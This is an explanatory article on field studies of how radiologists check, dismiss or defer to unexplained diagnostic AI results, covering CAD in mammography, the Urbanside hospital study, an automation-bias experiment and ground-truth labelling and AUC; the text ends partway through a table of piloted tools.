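# How professionals question, ignore and work around unexplained AI diagnostic tools: the evidence from field studies

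## What do diagnostic AI tools show their users, and what do they leave out?

Diagnostic AI tools are programs that analyse medical data, most often images such as X-rays, mammograms and CT scans, and return a result relevant to a diagnosis. The result might be a circle around a spot on a lung, a cancer risk score, or the volume of a prostate. A doctor usually reads the same image and signs the final report. Radiology, the specialty that interprets medical images, accounted for about three-quarters of the roughly 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine.

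Many diagnostic AI tools give no reason for a result. A radiologist who sees healthy tissue in an area the software has circled has to decide, with little help from the screen, whether the software is wrong or they have missed something. Researchers have observed and interviewed professionals in this position, mostly in hospitals, and they disagree about why experts dismiss the tools. Some think it is because the tools give no reasons. Others put more weight on false alarms, slow software and results that arrive at the wrong moment. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of what appears on the screen and when it appears.

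### One scan, from the machine to the signed report

When a clinician orders a chest X-ray, they write a referral, a short note on the patient's condition and the question the image should answer. A radiographer takes the image, which goes onto a work list in the hospital's image archive. In *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) describe the radiologist's three steps as selecting the next scan from the list, interpreting it and reporting on it. They watched this work for 67 hours at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya between April 2021 and February 2023, and found the steps much the same in both countries.

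Radiologists estimate that the simplest X-rays take 30 seconds to five minutes and harder ones take five to 15 minutes, including the time to pick the scan and send the report. They have to fit any check on an AI result into that time.

Radiologists also use a lot of information that isn't in the image. Air in the abdomen is normal on an X-ray after surgery, but on a routine X-ray it requires immediate action. Radiologists know which situation applies from the referral and the patient's history. Software that receives only the image doesn't have that information.

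Before a radiologist reads a scan, AI software can clean up the image or move the scan up the work list, which radiologists call triage. During the reading, it can add marks or measurements to the image. After the reading, it can compare the written report with the image and raise an alert if the two disagree, which the radiologists in Denmark and Kenya said they would like. The timing affects the radiologist's own judgment. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, points out that a trainee who opens a scan already flagged as an emergency has lost the chance to assess it without that prompt.

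### Marks, scores, measurements and places in a queue

*How AI should be used in radiology*, an analysis of 139 commercial products on the European market in 2022, sorted them by function into quantification, detection, diagnosis, triage and image enhancement. Enhancement only alters the image, but each of the other types gives the radiologist a different kind of result and leaves out different information.

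Detection software marks images with a circle or arrow. The FDA defines it as software meant to mark, highlight or otherwise direct attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. A mark alone shows the location of a possible abnormality but not which feature triggered the mark. Unmarked areas are harder still to interpret, because the software may have analysed them and found nothing, or they may contain an abnormality it was never trained to find. A lung-nodule detector, for example, will leave a broken rib unmarked.

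A risk score reduces the whole image to one number, and may not show where in the image the suspected problem is. Different products may use different scales, so a 7 from one vendor can mean something quite different from a 7 from another. A score of 80 out of 100 also doesn't necessarily mean that 80 in 100 patients with that score are ill.

Measurements are the most common output. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 US authorisations and found that quantitative image analysis was still the leading use, though its share had recently declined. When the software displays the outline it measured, a radiologist can check it by eye or redraw it, which makes a measurement easier to verify than a score. If the software shows only a number, the radiologist cannot see whether it measured the right thing.

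Triage software shows its users the least. Under the US rule, which FindLaw reproduces, such a device notifies clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting but does not mark a specific place in the image or direct them to one. The FDA's product entry likewise excludes any information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. The radiologist learns that the scan has been given priority but must search it unaided. The software's analysis may well contain a location, but regulation keeps it out of what the radiologist sees.

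Even so, reordering the queue can speed up reports on urgent cases. The 2026 review cites a hospital deployment in which reordering cut the average time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for scans that showed a clot in the lungs. It also cites a simulation in which the average time fell for collapsed lungs and other critical findings, but the longest waits could grow unless the designers added safeguards. The list does not show which patients were moved down to make room for others.

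### Why this result, and how did anyone test the tool?

A radiologist who doubts a mark the software has made on a patient's scan may want to know why it marked that spot. The radiologist may also have questions about the product itself, such as whose scans the company trained it on and how well it did in tests. Researchers often call both kinds of missing information "opacity" or the "black box", but the remedies have little in common.

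Opacity in use is the inability to find out, at the moment of decision, why a tool gave a particular result. It comes largely from the way the software works. Most current image-analysis tools are deep neural networks, which take in an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up, and passes the sums to another layer that does the same, and so on until the last layer produces a score. To set the weights, often millions of them, developers feed in thousands of images with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores match the answers.

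A drug-interaction warning in an electronic patient record follows a written rule, which a doctor can read to judge whether it applies. A neural network has no such rule to display. The machine records every step of its calculation, but no step is labelled "irregular border" or "larger than last year". Specialists can study the calculation at length in a laboratory, but a radiologist with five minutes doesn't have time to do so. Charles Kahn, editor of the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the resulting doubt to Knowable Magazine, saying that a mark on seemingly normal tissue may be an error or may reflect something too subtle for the human eye.

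Some products show a heat map, a layer of colour over the image that is hottest where the pixels did most to raise the score. This is an explanation in the broad sense of anything a tool shows to indicate why it gave a result. A heat map shows the radiologist where to look, often somewhere they have already looked, but not what in that region raised the score. The location can also be wrong. The 2026 review cites a test on chest X-rays in which some heat-map methods scored between 0.024 and 0.16 for locating disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

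Companies publicly disclose little about how they built and tested their tools. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) used 55 questions to assess the public documents available in January 2023 for 14 radiology products with European certification. For the median product, the documents contained answers to 29.1 per cent of the questions. Only five products had any public information about where their training data came from, three about how people had labelled the images (the labels that serve as "ground truth"), and one about whether its explanations had passed any test.

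European law requires clinical evidence before certification, but the regulators' files are not public, so hospitals depend on journal articles. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66 per cent of 173 certified products in March 2023, up from 36 per cent of 100 products in 2020. That is progress, though fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor. American summaries also often omit basic details. Of the 691 cleared devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 46.7 per cent had summaries that did not give the study design, and 53.3 per cent had summaries that did not give the sample size. In August 2026, HealthDay (2026) reported a count in which only three of 1,357 authorised devices had undergone an evaluation of clinical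 effectiveness.

Even if a vendor published all its test data, a radiologist would still not know why the tool circled a particular spot on a patient's lung. A perfect heat map would not show whether the training scans included patients like this one.

### What a positive result is worth

When vendors do publish test results, they usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test calls positive, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it calls negative. A radiologist who sees a mark also needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that turn out to be true disease. It depends heavily on how common the disease is, so it cannot be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone.

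Real rates make the point. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied US breast screening from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists who read with software assistance had a sensitivity of 85.3 per cent and a specificity of 91.6 per cent, and about five mammograms in every 1,000 came from a woman with cancer. Applied to 10,000 mammograms, those rates give:

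| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive call | 43 | 836 | 879 |
| Negative call | 7 | 9,114 | 9,121 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 43 out of 879, or about 5 per cent. About 19 of every 20 positive calls are therefore false alarms, even though the process is right more than nine times in ten overall. If the sensitivity and specificity were the same in a clinic where one patient in ten has cancer, there would be 853 true positives and 756 false ones, and a positive call would be right slightly more often than not.

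An override is a final judgment that differs from the tool's output. When a disease is rare, most positive results are false, so a careful expert should override most of them. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of dismissal, the habit of setting results aside without examining them.

### Computer-aided detection, the earlier experiment

Long before deep learning, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), which put unexplained marks on mammograms where it found patterns suggestive of cancer. According to the review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, radiologists generally read the image first and then went through the marks as a second check.

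The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, but three years later it was used in fewer than 5 per cent of US screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for readings that used CAD. Lehman and colleagues report that by 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74 per cent. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that by 2016 more than 92 per cent of US facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system.

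Two large studies found no clear benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. Joshua Fenton and colleagues analysed 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with CAD, 32 per cent more women had to return for further tests and 20 per cent more had a biopsy, with no clear gain in early detection. Those radiologists were early users of an early product, but Lehman and colleagues also found no benefit in 625,625 digital mammograms from later years, even after leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Among 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with CAD and 89.6 per cent without it, though the researchers advise caution about that subgroup.

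The most likely reason is the large number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to discount between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* gives a lower rate, one to two false prompts per case, but draws the same conclusion. Missing marks also did harm, since radiologists in an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it.

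Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks came without explanations, and nearly all of them were wrong. Researchers cannot use screening records to separate the effects of these two facts. A radiologist might have ignored the marks because they lacked an explanation, or because experience had shown that they were usually wrong.

### How many radiologists use AI in 2026

In the United Kingdom, 75 per cent of radiology departments now use AI, up from 69 per cent in 2024, and 58 per cent use it to help pick out features on scans. These figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, which draws on a 2025 census of every clinical director of radiology in the country. The college says AI is not yet reducing radiologists' overall workload. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, gives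 one reason in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, he says, because they have to check whether each detection is true or false.

A department may own an AI tool that many of its staff seldom use. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* reports a 2025 survey of 708 radiologists in 50 countries, in which 57 per cent did not use AI routinely. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports the American Medical Association's finding that 81 per cent of US physicians use AI, but this broader figure needs even more care because it mostly reflects help with research summaries and paperwork.

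### What a researcher in the reading room can see

Researchers use field studies, which examine people doing their real work, to learn what happens between owning a tool and acting on its results. Usage logs cover the most cases, often thousands, and can record who opened a result, for how long, and whether the final report agreed with it. Antonopoulos, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 20-centre network that combined quantitative data with a survey and found that 91 per cent of its radiologists had used AI tools. But a log entry looks the same whether the radiologist studied the tool's mark and agreed with it or had already decided and dismissed it.

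Interviews can recover the reasoning behind a click, but people often remember their reasoning as neater than it was, and they like to appear diligent. In observation, a researcher sits near the workstation and notes what people do as they do it. Shadowing means following one person through a shift, including the phone calls, interruptions and corridor consultations that logs don't record. The best-known field study of unexplained diagnostic tools, set in three departments of one hospital, relied heavily on observation.

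Zając and colleagues chose observation because written and oral accounts often distort how work gets done, intentionally or not. At one of the Kenyan hospitals they studied, the software let clinicians flag a scan as urgent, which a questionnaire about the system's features would have recorded as a strength. But clinicians flagged every scan, though almost none was urgent, so the radiologists ignored the flag. Explaining the flag would not have helped, because its meaning was already clear.

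Observational studies have limitations, partly because people may work more carefully when a stranger is watching. Zając and colleagues recruited partly through professional contacts, let participants decide how long each visit lasted (from half an hour to 16 hours), and stepped out whenever patients came in. Observing a few dozen people also cannot establish whether a tool makes diagnoses more accurate. That requires following up patients on the scale of the CAD studies.

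Findings from fieldwork also go out of date quickly. The study in Denmark and Kenya was published in 2025, but it describes working practices from 2021 to 2023. Only one participant used AI every day, although several sites had it available, and none mentioned language models, which can write out reasons in full sentences.

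## What do radiologists do when an unexplained result contradicts them?

The fullest account of how radiologists work with unexplained results is *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022). The researchers followed 40 radiologists for ten months from January 2019 at a teaching hospital they call Urbanside, in a large American city. They observed for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. They heard much of the radiologists' reasoning because the radiologists also taught students and talked through their cases aloud.

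Three departments took part, each with its own tool. Chest radiologists had software that circled possible nodules, small spots in the lung that may be early cancer. Breast radiologists had software that marked mammograms, and pediatric radiologists had software that estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. All three tools used neural networks, had done well in published tests and provided no explanation for their results. US rules did not allow approved products to keep learning in use, so the tools did not change during the study.

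At Urbanside, radiologists formed their own view before opening the AI result, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed. The 2019 software is now outdated, but comparing the three tools is still useful because radiologists treated them very differently even though they were about equally opaque.

### Lung scans: back to the image

A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that the radiologist scrolls through. A nodule looks like a small white circle, but so do hundreds of harmless things, including blood vessels. Scrolling helps the radiologist tell a nodule from a vessel, because a vessel continues from slice to slice and a nodule stops abruptly. Ribs hide some of the tissue, and the radiologists worried a lot about missing something.

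When the radiologist clicked an icon, the display jumped to the first spot the software had circled. Usually the software had circled places the radiologist had passed over, but sometimes it had left out a nodule the radiologist had found. One radiologist, Dr V, wondered how it could count one spot as a nodule and not another.

Dr T had finished his own reading when the software circled three places he had not flagged. All three puzzled him. He went back to the CT images, examined each place, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

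Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation practices", meaning the ways experts relate an AI result to their own knowledge. The lung readers zoomed in on the marked spot and scrolled back and forth through the tissue around it. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's shape and density, and looked up earlier scans to see whether it had changed. The term "interrogation" is slightly misleading, because the radiologists were examining the patient's images, not the software. Dr T learned more about the places the software had circled, but still had no better idea why it had circled them.

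Radiologists can also override a result after interrogating it. Dr F looked quickly at two unexpected circles, recognised protruding bone that can resemble a nodule, and rejected both. He still thought the extra time was worthwhile. Dr V had come to depend on the tool. When its results failed to load one afternoon, she messaged the technician, then phoned, and started on another patient while she waited. After learning that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool's results.

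The researchers call the lung radiologists' approach "engaged augmentation", which means that the expert examines the AI result and is willing to change their judgment because of it.

### Mammograms: a glance, then the next patient

Each breast radiologist at Urbanside assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, averaging under three minutes each. Each mammogram had eight views, four flat and four three-dimensional. Faint early cancers were hard to spot in white tissue. Deciding whether a visible abnormality was cancer was even harder, and colleagues often disagreed.

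The software marked a mass with a star, calcifications (tiny flecks of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer) with a triangle, and both together with a plus sign. It did not show how suspicious each marked area was. Dr C could see no difference between some marked calcifications and the unmarked ones nearby.

Most of the time the radiologists glanced at the marked spot and moved on. "I blow so many things off," Dr G said. Dr Z dismissed a mark on a mass that was already visible in images from a couple of years before. They gave missing marks no more weight. Dr I explained that if a radiologist was worried about an area, the lack of a mark was no reason to call off a biopsy.

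In one case, a colleague of Dr L's had called a woman back for more images because of a suspicious area. When Dr L opened the original mammogram a week later, she noticed that the software had not marked that area. She studied the new images and recorded the area as benign. If the colleague had given weight to the missing mark, the woman might have avoided the second visit. But no one at Urbanside followed her long enough to confirm that she was healthy, and a policy of trusting missing marks could have left another woman's cancer undetected.

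This is unengaged augmentation, in which the expert opens the AI result but accepts or ignores it without examining it.

The breast radiologists' impatience came from years of experience. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an interim report on the same fieldwork, calls both cancer tools "CAD", the name of the older mammography software whose false marks had far outnumbered its true ones. The vendor had updated the product many times since, but one breast radiologist still said in 2019 that "CAD sucks". Lebovitz suggests that users had settled on their opinions of the tools early and had no way of noticing if the software later improved.

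### Bone age: an answer that the reference book could not test

Doctors order a bone-age test when a child's growth or puberty is delayed, partly to decide whether to treat the child with growth hormone. The radiologist looks through a book of standard hand X-rays, one for each year of age, to find the closest match to the child's. A table in the book shows whether the result is normal for the child's actual age. Urbanside's radiologists thought the task was easy, and one said that anyone with a high-school education could do it.

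The hospital introduced its bone-age software in 2018, and the pediatric radiologists welcomed it. The software entered a bone-age estimate in the draft report before the radiologist opened the case. In about a third of cases, that estimate roughly matched the radiologist's own.

Dr D estimated one boy's bone age at between eight and nine. The software's estimate was between nine and ten, closer to ten. She said she would try to find out why, but rechecking the X-ray and the reference book showed her nothing new, and she kept her estimate. Dr T had been able to change the contrast on his lung scan, scroll through neighbouring slices and open older scans, whereas Dr D had only one flat image and the book she had already consulted.

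The format of the answers made things worse, because the software gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, for which the book has no picture. Dr D said she would have no answer if anyone asked how she knew such a figure was right. She and a colleague, Dr A, also tried to guess whether the software was relying on the wrist bones, which they would have trusted less than the fingers. Neither could find out. A heat map existed for this algorithm, but the hospital had not installed it.

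Many of these disagreements may have been too small to matter. In a case from Lebovitz's interim report, the radiologist judged a patient's bone age to be 19 and the software's figure was 17 years 4 months. Both counted as normal. A radiologist with 40 or 50 other examinations to report that day had little reason to work out which was right.

### How the researchers explain the difference

Lebovitz and colleagues turn these observations into a model in which an expert forms a judgment and then sees an AI result that differs. The expert can't find out why it differs (opacity in use) and becomes less certain than before. An expert who interrogates the result then accepts it, rejects it or combines it with the original judgment, and ends up more certain. An expert who doesn't interrogate it either ignores the result or accepts it blindly.

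All three departments at Urbanside spent extra time on their cases, including simple ones, because the software produced a result for every case, whether or not radiologists wanted one, and no one could question it about the result. An extra opinion normally makes people more confident, or at least gives them something to discuss. A radiologist who disagrees with a colleague, for example, can ask what the colleague saw.

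The most important fact in the dispute over why experts dismiss AI tools is that the lung radiologists used theirs. Their software was as opaque as the products in the breast and children's departments, so the lack of an explanation cannot by itself have caused the dismissal there. Opacity may still have contributed, because it made results harder to check, and some departments could take on that extra work more easily than others.

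The researchers suggest three possible reasons, for further study, why only the lung readers made this extra effort: how far the tool reduces the expert's uncertainty, how much time pressure the expert is under, and how rich the other evidence is. The departments differed in all three respects and in several others, so it is hard to tell which differences mattered.

| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
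|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT slices with adjustable contrast | Eight mammogram views | One hand X-ray |
| Other evidence | Earlier scans, medical history | Earlier mammograms, medical history, sometimes ultrasound | Book of standard images |
| Main doubt before seeing the AI result | Have I missed a nodule? | Is this abnormality cancer? | Little doubt |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day | Seven or eight tests among 40–50 other examinations |
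| AI result | Circle | Star, triangle or plus sign | Age in years and months |
| Usual response | Interrogation, often a changed view | Quick look, rarely a change | Second look at the same evidence, rarely a change |

Having rich evidence to examine helps explain why the lung readers responded differently from the bone-age readers, but it explains less about the breast radiologists. They could zoom, scroll through three-dimensional views and compare several years of images, but they did all of that in their first reading and seldom repeated it to check the software's results. Time pressure explains their behavior better, though it fits the bone-age readers less well, since they were also busy but did stop to puzzle over the results.

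The tool's ability to reduce uncertainty is an explanation that fits all three departments, but the argument is partly circular. Radiologists find out whether a mark is useful by examining it, so those who have stopped examining marks will go on believing that the marks are useless, however good the software is.

The table suggests another cause, the kind of doubt the reader had. A circle helps a lung reader who fears having overlooked a nodule, because it shows where to look, and a minute of scrolling may settle the question. A breast reader has often seen the marked spot already and wants to know whether it is cancer, and a triangle on the spot does almost nothing to answer that. It may also be unfair to say that Dr Z did not examine the mark on the old mass, because Dr Z had examined the mass before the mark appeared. An observer who watches only what happens after the click would miss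 that earlier examination.

False alarms could explain a good deal as well, but the researchers do not report what share of each tool's marks were correct.

### What radiologists have said since

More recent studies give some support to time and usefulness as causes. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists with AI experience from hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. All 18 named speed or time saved as a key factor in whether they would use a tool, and 17 named accuracy and reliability as a factor in trust. Only nine brought up transparency, and most of the 18 said they did not need full technical details. Three would accept some false positives if they could check them quickly.

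*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, covers radiologists who read scans remotely with software that looks for bleeding in the skull. A third (22 of 65) agreed that the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits. They were also much more willing to trust the software when it agreed with them than when it didn't, although a second opinion is most useful when it differs.

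Radiologists may depend less on rich image evidence to check an AI result than the Urbanside findings suggested. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays daily for four years. They said they read the image, consulted the software, then looked again wherever it had flagged something new. This is much like the lung readers' routine, even though a chest X-ray is a single flat image with far less to examine than a CT scan. However, these radiologists read only about 31 chest X-rays a day on average, their tools often showed heat maps, and no one observed whether they checked as faithfully as they said.

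### A less tidy version from 2019

Unlike the 2022 article, Lebovitz's interim report, which covers 34 radiologists and just over 500 decisions, groups the lung readers with the breast readers. It describes both groups as pausing briefly over the marks, concluding that most were false and rarely changing a diagnosis. In the 2022 article, the lung readers "regularly updated" their opinions.

The later article draws on about twice as many cases, so the researchers may have seen more revisions in the remaining months, or they may have read the same notes more closely. Neither publication reports how often a lung reader changed a diagnosis. The 2019 publication quotes a chest radiologist who said that the software occasionally picked up something real, but that she took it "with a grain of salt" because it marked so much normal tissue. The 2022 article attributes the same praise to Dr V but omits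 the qualification.

The bone-age readers corrected the software's answer in over 68 per cent of cases, by anything from one month to two and a half years, but they look less closed-minded in the earlier version. In the report's account of the boy aged eight or nine, the radiologist adds that she sometimes changes her mind after seeing the software's answer. Another radiologist had started to give ages in years and months herself, and supposed she had picked up the habit from the software.

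The interim report and the 2022 article also differ on seniority. The interim report describes senior radiologists who skipped the cancer software when they were rushed, and trainees who consulted it earnestly. The 2022 article reports that seniors and juniors used the tools in similar ways, but its 40 radiologists do not include residents, the least experienced group in the earlier count.

This evidence does not overturn the comparison between departments, but it suggests that they differ in degree, with radiologists in each department questioning some AI results and dismissing others. The 2022 model separates these two responses more sharply.

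### Accepting a result without looking

In unengaged augmentation, a radiologist either ignores or adopts a result without examining it. Nearly all of the Urbanside examples are of ignoring, possibly because it is easier to observe. A radiologist who dismisses a mark usually criticizes it aloud, while one who adopts the software's answer signs the report without comment.

Radiologists do sometimes seem to accept the software's result when it differs from their own. The bone-age software put its answer into the draft report, and one radiologist in the interim report was content to leave 14 years 2 months in place when his own estimate was 14. Even the lung radiologists, who engaged with their tool, questioned its results only when they differed from their own. When neither Dr W nor the software had found any nodules, she said "okay, we're good!", so a nodule that both had missed would have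 gone unnoticed. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that unengaged use is closer to automation than to augmentation, even if the hospital calls it augmentation.

Observers in a reading room can't easily tell when a radiologist is wrong to accept the software's result, because the right answer is usually unknown. In an experiment, researchers can choose cases with known answers and decide when the software will be wrong.

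### Thinking aloud with advice that is sometimes wrong

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, studied how 68 novices (medical students and doctors in their first year of practice) and 12 experienced radiologists in Germany responded to unexplained diagnostic advice. Participants thought aloud as they decided whether each of three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common and serious lung disease. They saw a CT image for the first patient. For the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements and a line of advice that read either "COPD" or "NO COPD", with no reason given.

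The researchers wrote the advice themselves and told participants that it was 90 per cent accurate, but made it right for one patient and wrong for the other, in random order. The image and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so anyone who checked the advice against them had a fair chance of catching the error. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses among the 47 novices in the main experiment and among the experienced radiologists.

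| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 77% | 90% | 55% |
| Experienced radiologists | 83% | 83% | 67% |

Of the 44 novices who noticed the incorrect advice, 36 had first reached the correct diagnosis on their own. Only 24 gave it as their final answer, so at least 12 abandoned a correct diagnosis. The experienced group is too small to support strong conclusions, since 67 per cent is only eight of 12 people, and the differences from the novices were not statistically significant.

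In the recordings, some participants felt no conflict, either because the advice matched a view they had formed from the data or because they had based their view on the advice. When the advice did contradict them, some only asked themselves whether they or the software were more likely to be right, and did not return to the patient's data. Participant 20, a novice, correctly suspected COPD, but when she saw the opposite advice she reflected that she was no expert and followed the advice instead. She said that in real life she would have asked a specialist. Experienced radiologists were more likely to trust themselves and ignore the advice, even when it was correct.

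Others went back to the data but considered only the evidence for one side. Some retraced their own reasoning with the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. Dr D's second check of the bone-age book resembles this. Some searched for evidence that would support the software. Participant 11 had noted several signs of COPD when he saw the advice "NO COPD", and he settled on emphysema, a form of lung damage that often occurs in COPD. This diagnosis let him agree with the software and still call the patient ill, but it was wrong.

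A few participants looked for a reason why the software had failed. Participant 17 decided that one measurement, which seemed not to fit, had caused the error. She was right to reject the advice, but her explanation was false, because the researchers had made up the advice and nothing was wrong with the measurement. Participants who explained the advice away like this were about as confident as those who had weighed both sides properly (average ratings of 3.34 and 3.30).

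In the Urbanside model, interrogation ends with greater certainty, but a radiologist who has found a reason to reject a mark will feel surer whether or not the reason is true. Dr F was probably right that he was seeing protruding bones, but an observer who noted only his confidence could not have known that.

Jussupow and colleagues found that the most reliable approach, which they call active consideration, was to retrace one's own reasoning and also ask what in the data could have led to the software's answer. Participant 18 deliberately read the image and table before looking at the advice. When she saw that it contradicted her, she went through the image again from top to bottom, accepted that the signs were milder than in her previous patient, and kept her correct diagnosis of COPD. The researchers acknowledge that this takes time and may not always be efficient in a busy clinic.

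The researchers also varied when the advice appeared. In the main experiment, participants saw it together with everything else. A further 21 novices, and eight of the 12 experienced radiologists, saw it only after the image and the measurements. Fewer people then built their diagnosis on the advice, but many more ignored it. Urbanside used the same order, with radiologists forming their own view before seeing the software's. That rule protects independent judgment, but it may also have made the software easier to dismiss.

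The experiment is a limited guide to hospital work. Participants could not consult a colleague, look up a patient's history or order another scan, and half of the advice was wrong, far more than they had been told to expect. The researchers estimate that if 90 per cent of the advice had been right, the novices would have been about 87 per cent accurate, which is better than they were alone.

### Were the engaged radiologists more accurate?

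Lebovitz and colleagues did not have long-term results for the patients, so they say they cannot tell whether ignoring the breast software helped or harmed anyone. Dr T's two extra nodules may have been early cancers, or harmless spots that caused the patient worry. The researchers would prefer tools that are easier to understand, and they do not recommend interrogation as an ideal. They also warn that experts who routinely change their judgments to match the software's results may repeat its errors.

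Whether a radiologist should defer to the software depends on which of them is more often right when they disagree, and this varies a great deal. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, compares the readings of both with known answers. The software was right in 174 of the 319 readings where it disagreed with consultants (55 per cent), and in 67 per cent of those where it disagreed with junior residents.

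*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports a 2025 test on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. In 86 instances at least five radiologists contradicted the software, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. Most of the software's errors were missed fractures. Deferring to the software in these disagreements would usually have been a mistake, even after careful checking.

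Both of these tests had an answer key, which a working radiologist doesn't have. Some evidence can still turn up later in the patient's record. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, uses follow-up scans as a partial check on radiologists' overrides.

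## How do experts test the labels and validation evidence behind a tool?

Every test of diagnostic software needs a set of labels to treat as the correct answers, which developers call the ground truth. They use these labels to train the tool and then to score it on cases held back from training. A shadow on a mammogram is harder to label than a photograph of a cat, because developers have to choose between a biopsy result (which most women never have), the diagnosis in the patient's record, and the opinion of radiologists who re-read the image.

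A radiologist reading a patient's scan has no time to investigate that choice, but the people who decide whether the hospital should have the tool can. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 of these people at Urbanside from January to November 2019 as they evaluated five machine-learning tools. The researchers call them managers, but most were doctors who still read scans every day or every week. The researchers observed 31 of their meetings and held 22 interviews.

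### The score that managers looked at first

The managers began with the area under the curve (AUC), a score between 0 and 1 that developers report in their papers and sales material. Radiologists have used it for decades to compare imaging equipment, so they trusted it readily. One manager looked to the AUC to tell when a tool became "better than what we would do on our own".

A tool of this kind gives each scan a number, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a scan counts as positive. A low cut-off catches nearly every scan labelled as diseased but also flags many labelled as healthy. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more disease. To draw the curve, a tester plots the share of diseased scans the tool catches against the share of healthy scans it wrongly flags, at every cut-off. The AUC is the area under this curve. Guessing scores about 0.5, and a perfect tool scores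 1.

The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen diseased scan a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half.

In an invented example with five scans, a tool gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three scans labelled as cancer, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two labelled as healthy. Matching each cancer scan with each healthy one makes six pairs, and the tool scores the cancer scan higher in five of them, so its AUC is 0.83. Correcting a single label can change the AUC even though the tool's scores stay the same. If the labeller had missed a cancer on the scan that scored 0.5, correcting that label would raise the AUC to 1. If the labeller had instead mistaken a harmless cyst for cancer on the scan that scored 0.9, the correction would lower the AUC to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

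A high AUC shows only that a tool agrees with its labels. Lifshitz-Assaf, writing for Warwick Business School, describes it as performance on the designers' "own terms".

A second invented example shows how much this can matter. A tool gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 100 patients and matches the label for 95 of them. Biopsies of all 100 then show that 85 labels were right and 15 were wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the tool and the label is right whenever they disagree. The tool was therefore right for 90 patients (85 + 5) if all five disagreements were with wrong labels, but for only 80 (85 − 5) if all five were with right labels.

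So the tool's accuracy against biopsy can be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent, and only the biopsy results can narrow that range. A rival tool that matched all 100 labels would score higher against the labels, but it would be right for exactly 85 patients and might therefore be less accurate against biopsy than the first tool.

### Five tools, tried on the hospital's own scans

The managers chose five tools with impressive published scores and piloted each one using labels from Urbanside's own experts. The scores in the table are AUCs, except for the brain-tumour tool, whose score measures how well two outlines overlap.

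| Tool | Promise | Developer's labels | Developer's score | Labels in the hospital's pilot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Faster, more accurate readings | Average of three pediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two pediatric radiologists | Further exploration |
| Chest X-ray triage | Urgent cases read sooner | Diagnoses by four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Further exploration |
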